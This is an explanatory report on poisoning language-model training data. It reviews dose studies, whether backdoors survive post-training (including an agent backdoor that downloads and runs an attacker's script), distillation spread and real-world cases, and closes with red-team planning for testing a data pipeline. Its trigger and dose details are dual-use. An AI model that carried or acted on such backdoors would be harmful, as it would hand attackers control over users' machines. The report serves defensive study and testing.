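| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, even though their shares of the training data differed by a factor of ten. At an equal share of 0.01%, the effect was almost twice as large in the larger model. The number of poisoned tokens therefore again predicted the effect better than their share did. However, the larger model may learn more from each example, which would hide any effect of dilution.

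Fewer studies have tested false facts in this way. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% would be a million tokens, more than twice as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The study shows that a small share of false text can do harm, but not whether the same number of false articles would also do harm in a corpus ten times as large.

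### Does the poison survive post-training?

Most of these measurements come from models straight after pretraining, but an attacker needs the effect to last through post-training. Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor weakened slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. How fast it weakened depended on how they had distributed the poison, but with only three cases to compare, they drew no conclusion about why. They then fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

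The fine-tuning examples were meant to simulate safety training, with German answers representing harmful ones. This is a reasonable comparison for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because developers already train their models to refuse these. The results are less reassuring for a behaviour that nobody has thought to train against. Souly and colleagues say that they haven't tested realistic post-training. Some later work cites them as showing that backdoors survive it, but their results don't support that claim.

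According to Souly and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments survived clean post-training, but the backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not.

The planted brand preferences faded too. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the preference was 19.0 percentage points above the clean model's after pretraining. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples reduced this to 2.6 points. With only 0.001% of tokens poisoned, 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning. The team used only 20 test prompts for each of three pairs of companies, so such small differences could be due to chance. When the planted comments had no labels such as "Q" and "A", the preference started at 18.2 points and disappeared after fine-tuning.

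*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for agents, which are language models that carry out actions such as running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from an attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time, so one fixed command would give lasting control over what the agent did.

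The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help.

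The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of those with the rare string. Clean models never produced the command. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

Counting one success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can expect many users to meet the trigger. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is much lower, at 50.9% for file paths and 1.8% for the rare string. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance, the success rate over 32 attempts would be

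$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The actual figure of 10.5% is much lower because the successes were concentrated in a few prompts. For nearly nine prompts in ten, the rare string never worked.

The gap between the two triggers may also come from the tasks they appeared in. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated tasks and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. They also don't report how often the poisoned agents would run the attacker's script when asked to set up software from some other path, which would show how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name.

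Post-training made the file-path backdoor visible without weakening it. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 30.2% of prompts because it had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. The figure rose to 92.0% after the first fine-tuning stage and barely changed after that. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text and poison, so neither the share nor the amount of poison can explain the increase. However, results varied widely between runs, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle size.

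| Study | Planted behaviour | Poison | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Switches to German after a trigger | Varied | High success rate | Almost 0% |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion | Prefers one company, no trigger | 0.1%, about 52 million tokens | 19.0 points above clean model | 2.6 points above clean model |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Runs a command after a file path | 0.1%, about 100 million tokens | 30.2% in 32 attempts | 92.7% in 32 attempts, 50.9% in one |
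| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Runs a command after a rare string | 0.1%, about 100 million tokens | 0.4% in 32 attempts | 10.5% in 32 attempts, 1.8% in one |

Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor lasted while Graf and colleagues' brand preference faded, but both studies poisoned 0.1% of tokens, so the dose can't explain the difference. The measures explain part of it, because Graf and colleagues measured the shift in the model's average preference, which would barely register a rare but strong effect. But even the backdoor's single-attempt rate of 50.9% is far above any effect left in Graf and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

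A more likely reason is what the post-training taught. Souly and colleagues trained directly against the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues taught their agents to use the command line, which did not contradict what the agents had learned about one kind of file path. Graf and colleagues' chat examples may have changed how the model answers questions in general, including questions about which company is better.

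The variety of the poison could also matter. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies and repeated each text tens of thousands of times in the largest model's data. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 different documents on many topics and in many styles. Their most successful documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent did much worse, with a success rate of 3.2% for file paths. Hu and colleagues suggest that a belief can survive post-training more easily than a habit of responding in a certain way. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately by changing one factor at a time.

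Model size doesn't resolve the disagreement. Larger models kept more of the poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments and less in Graf and colleagues', even though the two studies tested overlapping ranges of model size.

### Would 250 documents be enough for a harmful agent?

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate after post-training was 0% for every model they tested, even over 32 attempts. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the goal was harder and the backdoor had to survive post-training. Their documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, or about 50,000 tokens in total.

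Their run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison, because those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With the rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts when given 32 attempts at each, and in 0.07% of single attempts. An amount of text that reliably made a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish therefore gave almost no control over a finished agent. A success rate of 0.07% could still matter if millions of people used the agent, but the figure comes from a single training run.

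These smaller experiments don't settle whether the share or the count matters for agents. Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger in three models and their differently sized corpora:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share poisoned | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

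The results are not similar across model sizes and do not rise with size, as we would expect if only the number of poisoned documents mattered. They also don't fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, as we would expect if only the poisoned share of the data mattered. Each row is a single run, and the runs at the higher dose already showed how much results can vary by chance. Finding out how many documents a harmful agent requires would mean repeating these experiments many times, which is expensive because of the pretraining involved.

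### Poisoning the post-training data directly

An attacker who can reach the post-training data avoids the problem of survival. Souly and colleagues tested whether the count also matters more than the share at this stage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and received a harmful answer. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. They summarised the results in a fitted formula:

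$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The required share falls from 3% to 0.034%, but the number of examples rises only slightly, hence the term "near-constant" in the study's title. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is unsafe to use for much larger datasets.

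They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German in more than 80% of triggered answers, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered far more than the size of the dataset. At the highest rate they tried, 20 examples were enough, and at the lowest they needed 90, so an estimate of the number needed is of little use without the training settings.

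The order of the examples also mattered. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the fine-tuning data. When it all came at the beginning, the clean examples that followed eventually removed the backdoor. A developer who fine-tunes in several stages may therefore be more exposed to poison in the last stage than in the first.

Researchers have planted other behaviours with similar numbers of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues report that Wan and colleagues (2023) used as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the human preference data used to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. They wanted a trigger that would make the finished model comply with harmful requests. The votes on chatbot answers described earlier are another form of preference data.

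An attack on fine-tuning data may not need a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested poison that affects one kind of task. In their main comparison, the poison was meant to make a model asked for a poem insert a year, an animal, a place or a name chosen by the attacker. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mixture.

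The researchers tried 16 configurations on each of 11 models. In its most vulnerable configuration, each model inserted the attacker's word in more than 70% of poems. The average over all models and configurations was 38.8%. The word appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks, so a tester who didn't ask for a poem would probably miss it.

Mentioning the word five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate. The rate fell as the requested text got longer, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. The models went through the data six times during training, so ten poisoned examples would probably achieve less if the developer used the data only once.

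Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison during fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues (2024) concluded that they are. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* describes a 72-billion-parameter model learning hidden harmful behaviour much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship with size among their 12 models. However, those models came from five families that also differ in other ways, which could hide a trend, and all had fewer than 72 billion parameters. Neither result suggests that a developer can rely on size for protection.

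### Poison that passes through another model

Much training data now comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". If the teacher is poisoned, the student can learn the bad behaviour without being trained on the original poisoned data. Sun and colleagues cite work by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) in which as few as 25 poisoned examples planted a bias in the teacher, which then spread to the student and grew stronger.

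Suppose the attacker's 25 examples make the teacher insert an advertisement into 40% of its travel advice, and the developer collects 5,000 pieces of that advice to train the student. Of these, 2,000 would contain the advertisement, 80 times as many as the attacker wrote. Checking where the student's data came from would lead to the teacher, not to the attacker.

Developers also use models to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before pretraining, which removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in web documents and had GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but random gibberish survived in only 1.2%. To have 250 poisoned documents left after rewriting, an attacker would need to plant about 380 containing the company claims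 or about 21,000 containing gibberish.

Rewriting can also break a backdoor while leaving harmful text in place. In documents that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer's content survived in 70% of cases and the trigger in only 6.7%. The rewritten training data would therefore still contain most of the harmful answers, but rarely together with the trigger.

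## Has anyone poisoned training data outside the laboratory?

Reports of real-world data poisoning often show only that someone published hostile content. For that content to poison a model, a developer must also have collected it and trained on it, and the training must have changed the model's behaviour. Each reported case therefore has to pass four tests:

1. Did someone publish or submit hostile content?
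2. Did the developer, or a crawler whose data developers use, collect it?
3. Did it enter the training data?
4. Did it change the model?

A false answer from a chatbot doesn't settle the fourth question, because the chatbot may have looked the claim up on the web. The table gives the answers that the public evidence supports for some of the best-known cases. The case in the last row has the best evidence on the third and fourth questions, although it isn't an attack on a model.

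| Case | Published? | Collected? | Entered training? | Changed the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| False spam reports to Gmail (2017–18) | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | Yes | Yes | Claimed, not shown | Claimed, not shown |
| Pravda network | Yes | Yes, by chatbots' search tools | Not known | Not known |
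| Poison Fountain (2025–26) | Yes | Yes, at least 14 documents | Not known | Not known |
| Nightshade | Probably | Not known | Not known | Only in experiments |
| Chinese state media | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in an experiment, probably in commercial models |

### Tay and the "repeat after me" command

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with a teenage persona, on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within a day, users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016).

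Tay passes the first two tests, because users sent the abuse and Tay received it. The other two depend on why Tay posted it. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) said the vulnerability made Tay repeat vile statements, and commented that Microsoft must have known that encouraging repetition was dangerous. If Tay was only repeating sentences on command, it hadn't learned anything from them.

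MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Tay as a case of poisoning. According to a copy of the record on the website PromptRiskDB, attackers used a "repeat after me" command to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay later used the attackers' language, unprompted, with users who had taken no part in the attack.

Abuse that Tay produced unprompted would be much better evidence of learning than abuse it repeated on command. But a chatbot can also store recent messages and reuse them in later replies without any change to its parameters. To settle whether users' messages changed Tay's parameters, Microsoft would have to explain how Tay used its conversations and publish logs showing how its replies changed for users who took no part in the attack. Tay is good evidence that strangers will attack a system that invites them to teach it, but it is a doubtful example of successful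 data poisoning.

### Mislabelled spam and altered ransomware

Spammers have a financial reason to poison spam filters, and they have an opportunity because filters must learn from strangers' mail and reports. Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, described attempts to poison Gmail's filter in *Attacks against machine learning*. Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to accept similar messages. Gmail faced at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

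This is a first-hand account by someone who could see the reports arriving, so the case passes the first two tests. Bursztein doesn't disclose whether Google trained on the false reports or whether the filter then let more spam through. He advises operators to limit how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, and if Google did this, many of the reports may have had little effect. The spammers' persistence could mean earlier attempts had worked, but false reports take so little effort that they are worth sending even if they usually fail.

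False feedback can also do harm even if no model is trained on it. Bursztein describes how a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its position in app stores. If a store ranks apps by their average rating, the app drops as soon as the ratings arrive.

Another *ATLAS* case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files to see how antivirus products classify them. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a research team at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. According to an early version of the record, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and all the samples had the same compile time. The team concluded that someone had used a program to generate variants of one original file. Most of the variants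 wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors still classified them as the ransomware.

The team also concluded that the variants had poisoned the dataset from which vendors' models learn to recognise this family, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The variants came from real ransomware, so a detector that looks for similar code would flag them even if it had never trained on them. A vendor could show poisoning by confirming that it trained on the variants and that its detector then made new mistakes, such as flagging harmless programs. The early version of the record lists its source as "None", and the uploader's motive is unknown.

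Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown that this kind of attack is possible. They added tiny malicious patterns to harmless software, which made antivirus products label it as malware. Many malware classifiers learn from such labels, so an attacker can poison them without directly controlling the labelling.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network had about 150 sites in early 2025 and republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that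 the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

Two audits got very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) sent 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives from Manchester and Bern to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and found little evidence of grooming. The chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8% (UTS, 2025).

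The audits used different questions and partly different chatbots, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Alyukov and colleagues, who call their own study small-scale, attribute the references they found to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If the only pages about an invented scandal are on Pravda sites, a chatbot that searches the web for it will find those pages. The share of false answers therefore depends heavily on how many of an auditor's questions are about such subjects.

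Neither percentage shows that any model learned the claims in training. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, it has probably just retrieved it, and when it repeats a claim without a link, the claim could have come from a search or from training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* nevertheless states as fact, alongside NewsGuard's figure, that the content entered training data.

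How quickly a chatbot repeats a planted claim can help show whether the claim came from training data or from retrieval. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website about technology reporters' skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. A developer couldn't have crawled the page, trained a new model on it and released that model within a day, so despite Schneier's title, the experiment shows how easily people can plant content for chatbots to retrieve.

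A better test for Pravda would be to turn off web search and ask models trained before and after the network published a claim the same questions. If only the later models repeated the claim, they would probably have learned it in training, but they could have learned it from the state media that Pravda copied.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Pravda content could get into training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the network's domains, along with others sanctioned under EU law. They knew of no earlier language model whose training data had been filtered for propaganda in this way. If they are right, other developers have relied on ordinary curation, which checks the form of a page more than its truth. Blocking the domains doesn't remove copies on other sites. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, notes that Wikipedia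 articles have quoted sources in the network, and many developers train on Wikipedia. None of this confirms that a particular model trained on Pravda articles or changed because of them.

### Propaganda that did reach training data

The evidence is much better for Chinese state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) compared state-coordinated news with CulturaX, a public training corpus. It found matching text in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

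Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorized distinctive phrases from state media. Given the first half of a phrase, the models completed it correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. A model is unlikely to guess such a phrase word for word, so it had probably trained on the ones it completed. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test with newer models, which completed the phrases substantially more often.

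To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. After as few as 6,400 state-media documents, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Nine annotators also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. This fits the experimental result but is weaker evidence, because Chinese and English training text differ in many other ways.

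The state controls its media mainly to influence people, and the study doesn't show that anyone published these articles to change a model, so this isn't data poisoning in the strict sense. But the study does suggest that a publisher with enough output can influence models without meaning to. The lack of proof that the Pravda network has affected models is therefore no reason to assume that it hasn't.

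### Poison Fountain and other recent cases

Poison Fountain's members ask website owners to expose crawlers to a supply of deliberately faulty code and text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* dates the project's release to December 2025, and the press reported on it the following month. *Futurism* quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The members regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and argue that regulation alone can't stop it because the technology is already widely available. An anonymous insider told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies.

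*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides evidence for the second test. Common Crawl stored 14 different documents from the project's own feed in the first half of 2026. Ten were code, and all ten passed the StarCoder2 filters. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories rather than web crawls, so this doesn't show that they entered a training set. Three text pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the prose from the same feed. The researchers found a page from another anti-crawler tool in the released corpus FineWeb, but FineWeb covers crawls only up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

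The true number of captured documents may be higher than 14. Other websites can pass on the project's output under their own addresses, and because the service generates new text for every request, nobody can find the copies by searching for a known document. However, the one independent installation the researchers checked had no record in Common Crawl, and the developer wrote more than half the posts in the project's Reddit community.

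The researchers did not train a model on the output, so its effect is unknown. The experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor are a poor guide, because Poison Fountain is meant to do general damage. That kind of damage probably depends more on the poison's share of the data, and 14 documents would be a negligible share.

Other reports from 2026 also need checking against the four tests. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and says that coordinated misinformation once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so this was probably a retrieval failure, as with the hot dogs. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, calls the threat "no longer theoretical" and cites malware found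 in a popular model repository in May 2026 and the *Nature Medicine* experiment on medical misinformation. Malware in a repository attacks the computers of people who download it, and the medical study was done in a laboratory. Trend Micro, another vendor, submitted a case to *ATLAS* and describes it as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" on a model hosted in the cloud. That description alone doesn't show whether a model trained on the altered data.

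### Artists who poison their own images

Some people poison training data to protect their own work. Many artists object that companies train image generators on their pictures without consent, and that these generators imitate their style and compete with them for work. An artist can ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler's operator can ignore the request. Tools that alter the images themselves don't need the operator's cooperation.

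Nightshade, released in January 2024, makes small changes to a picture that a person can barely see but that cause a model to extract features of a different subject. For example, a generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs might draw cats when a user asks for a dog. This resembles the feature-collision attacks on image classifiers. A related tool, Glaze, is meant to stop a model from copying an artist's style.

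In experiments cited in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, fewer than 100 images altered with the tool Nightshade could corrupt one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release, but the download count doesn't show how many altered images they put online or whether anyone trained a model on them. Nightshade may achieve what its supporters want without ruining a commercial model, because developers who fear damage have a reason to leave artists' work alone or pay for clean copies.

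Critics object that poisoning may harm people who took nothing from artists. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". For example, a small company that fine-tunes a free image model would inherit any poison in it. This objection is stronger against Poison Fountain than against Nightshade. Faulty code from a poisoned model could end up in software used by people who have never used a chatbot, whereas it is easy to notice when an image model draws a cat instead of a dog. Artists who use Nightshade also change only their own pictures.

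It is doubtful that the tools withstand countermeasures. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites follow-up studies in which this kind of protection weakened when model trainers adapted to it or used simple preprocessing, such as enlarging the images with software. These findings concern protective alterations in general and don't give a failure rate for Nightshade. In the Reddit communities it covered, the same study found 31 posts about bypassing the tools or training on altered images. Of these, 14 reported a removal tool, removal code or a training test in which the protection failed. The posts are anecdotes, and people are more likely to write about a successful bypass than a failed one.

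Artists are also at a disadvantage because they have to choose an alteration before publishing a picture and can't update the copies that crawlers have already collected, while a developer can try new countermeasures for years. The tool fails if the developer removes the alteration and trains on the picture, but if the developer detects altered pictures and discards them, the artist's work still stays out of the model.

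### Why missing proof says little

On the public evidence, none of these attacks clearly passes all four tests. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely the public would be to find out about a successful one. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an attacker has poisoned a major model. If $d$ is the chance that a successful attack would have become public by now, the probability after hearing of no such attack is

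$$P = \frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d) + 0.5} = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

The probability would fall to about 9% if 90% of successful attacks came to light, but would barely change, to 48.7%, if only 5% did.

For a hidden backdoor, $d$ is probably low, because neither ordinary users nor standard tests are likely to notice one, and an attacker who wants to use it later has reason to keep it secret. Attacks that damage a model's general performance are easier to notice, so the lack of confirmed cases is somewhat better evidence that they have not happened.

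Outsiders also lack the data to check. Companies that run commercial crawlers, including AI companies, don't publish what they fetch or store, and most developers don't release their training sets. A company that found poison in its own data might remove it and tell nobody, since an announcement would be embarrassing and might encourage imitators. Even for public image datasets, Carlini and colleagues' search for exploited domains could cover only a sample. Vectra AI reports that none of the analyst and survey sources it checked gives a figure for how often data poisoning happens.

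The same lack of information means we can't conclude that undetected poisoning is common either. Spammers and activists have tried to poison training data, but an attempt can fail because the content isn't collected, curation removes it, or training on it has no lasting effect. Someone with access to the pipeline can check each of these steps directly.

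## How does a red team plan a test of data collection?

A red team working with the developer tests data collection by sending harmless content along the routes an attacker would use and recording how far each item gets. A careless test could leave false text on a public website or put the team's content into a model that customers use, so most of the work is planning.

The software-security foundation OWASP publishes a free guide, *AI security testing*, through its AI Exchange. The guide lists the general steps in order: set objectives, study the system, identify threats, design attack scenarios, run them, assess the risks, fix the problems and test again. Its step-by-step procedures cover prompt injection and evasion, so a team testing for poisoned training data has to work out many of the details itself.

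Suppose a company sells home routers and runs a support chatbot. Customers rate the chatbot's answers and help each other on the company's forum, where the person who asked a question can mark a reply as the solution. Every Sunday night a program exports the week's ratings and posts, filters them, adds them to the data from earlier weeks and fine-tunes the chatbot. The new version goes live on Monday morning.

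### Permission and scope

The team needs written permission from the people responsible for the forum, the data and the model. The document should name the systems the team may touch, the accounts it will use, the dates, and someone who can stop the exercise at any time. If another firm hosts the forum, it must agree too. Forum posts contain personal data, so the team must either get approval from the company's privacy staff before copying any or write artificial posts instead.

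The moderators' manager should know about the exercise, but the moderators shouldn't know the dates, because they would probably check posts more carefully than usual.

The scope should exclude live sites that belong to other people, even if the company collects training data from them. A test post on someone else's forum wastes the moderators' time, may mislead readers, and may break the forum's rules or the law. Deleting the post may not remove every copy, because a crawler may have already saved the page, and other developers may then train on it.

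For any outside pages the router company uses, the team can instead alter saved copies, as Graf and colleagues did, and feed them in where the crawler normally delivers its pages. This doesn't show whether the site's moderators would have removed the post. The team has to estimate that from past edits, as Carlini and colleagues did for Wikipedia, or assume the moderators would have left it up.

### Who can write to the training data?

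A diagram of the system may be out of date, so it is safer to start with a finished training file and trace a sample of its records back to their origins. At the router company, the team might discover that the forum publishes emails sent to an old support address as posts. Anyone with an email address could add text to the training data without opening a forum account.

For each source, the team asks who can add, change or delete data, what checks the data before training, what the logs record, and how the company would undo a change. The team uses the answers to draw up a list of tests.

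| Entry point | Who can write to it | Test | What would count as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers | Any customer with an account | Submit many ratings from a few test accounts, including ratings for conversations that never took place | Accounts have no limit, or the system accepts ratings without a conversation |
| Forum posts | Any forum member, and possibly anyone who sends an email | Submit harmless posts, then edit some and delete others after moderation | The export includes unchecked edits or deleted posts |
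| "Solution" marks | The member who asked the question | Ask a question from one test account, answer it from another and mark the answer as the solution | One person with two accounts can create an example that the pipeline treats as trustworthy |
| Label corrections | Support staff and contractors | Change labels on test records with an ordinary staff login | The logs don't show who changed a label or what it was before |
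| Stored training files | Engineers and the export program | Alter a test record after filtering | Training starts without an alarm |
| The whole pipeline | Everyone above | Ask the operators to withdraw one week's data from one account | They can't find every copy or restore the previous model |

An account without limits is a finding even if nobody has abused it, because one patient person could supply most of the week's ratings. If nobody logs label changes, investigators can't distinguish a contractor's sabotage from an honest correction. The last row matters most after an attack. A company that learns in March that someone has been poisoning its forum since January needs to know which records to leave out when it retrains.

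Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) describes a case of this last problem. The security company found four issues in Ask Astro, an open-source chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The chatbot had no manual moderation and no way to delete a document, so an attacker could poison its answers and the operators would have had trouble stopping the attack. Ask Astro retrieves its documents instead of training on them, but a weekly training job with no way to delete data has the same weakness.

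The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers of retrieval systems report any source they did not test and treat an untested route as a finding. This is good advice for training data too. If the team runs out of time before it tests the email route, the report should say so, or managers may assume that the route is safe.

### Choosing an attacker and a pass mark

INSS, an Israeli security research institute, lists states, criminals, business competitors, insiders and people with few resources as possible attackers. The team should choose one with a reason to attack this chatbot and the means to do it. For the router company, a plausible choice is the owner of a dishonest repair business who wants the chatbot to send customers there. This person can open 20 forum accounts and write ten posts a week from each, but has no inside access and doesn't know how the filters work. A second exercise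 could simulate an attack by a contractor who corrects labels, since the forum's defences don't stop someone with a staff login.

The team also has to decide how much of the attack to carry out. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) explains that Google generally uses "red teaming" for an end-to-end simulation of an attacker pursuing a goal in a specific scenario, and "adversarial testing" for work on the individual parts of a system. In the router example, sending thousands of ratings to the program that receives them would test one part. An end-to-end simulation would start with new forum accounts and finish with a test copy of the chatbot recommending a fictional repair business.

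Testing the parts separately takes less work and shows which control failed. It can miss a weakness that arises only when several controls work together, such as a spam filter that accepts any post marked as a solution. It makes sense to test the parts first and run the simulation once the obvious faults are fixed.

The hypothesis should be specific enough to be wrong. "The forum is vulnerable" is no use. A better one is that 20 ordinary accounts, posting for four weeks, can get more than ten posts into the training data without setting off an alarm. The attacker would make

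$$20 \times 10 \times 4 = 800$$

attempts, so the pipeline passes if it lets through no more than ten of them, or 1.25%.

The limit of ten is a judgement. Ten poisoned examples were enough in Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but nobody knows how many would be enough for this chatbot, so the team should choose a cautious limit and explain why. It should choose before the test, because afterwards people will be tempted to pick a limit that the pipeline has met.

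The limit also depends on how long the company keeps its data. If each version trains on a year of posts, the same attacker gets 10,400 attempts, and the pipeline can let through no more than about 0.1% of them. A filter that is good enough for a chatbot trained on one month of posts may therefore be far too weak for one trained on a year of posts.

A pipeline that rejected everything would pass this test but be useless, so the team should also send ordinary posts through it and set a second limit. For example, the pipeline must still accept at least 95% of the good posts it accepted before. A third limit could cover recovery, such as withdrawing all the test posts within one working day.

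### Building an isolated copy

The team should run the test on a copy of the pipeline that can't send anything to the real one. *Testing the limits of generative AI*, an article by Owen-Jackson published by IBM, describes red teams simulating poisoning in a sandbox with no connection to production systems. The router company would copy the forum software, export program, filters and training job, with the same versions and settings. The copy needs its own storage and passwords, because with the real ones, one wrong file path could put test posts into Monday's chatbot.

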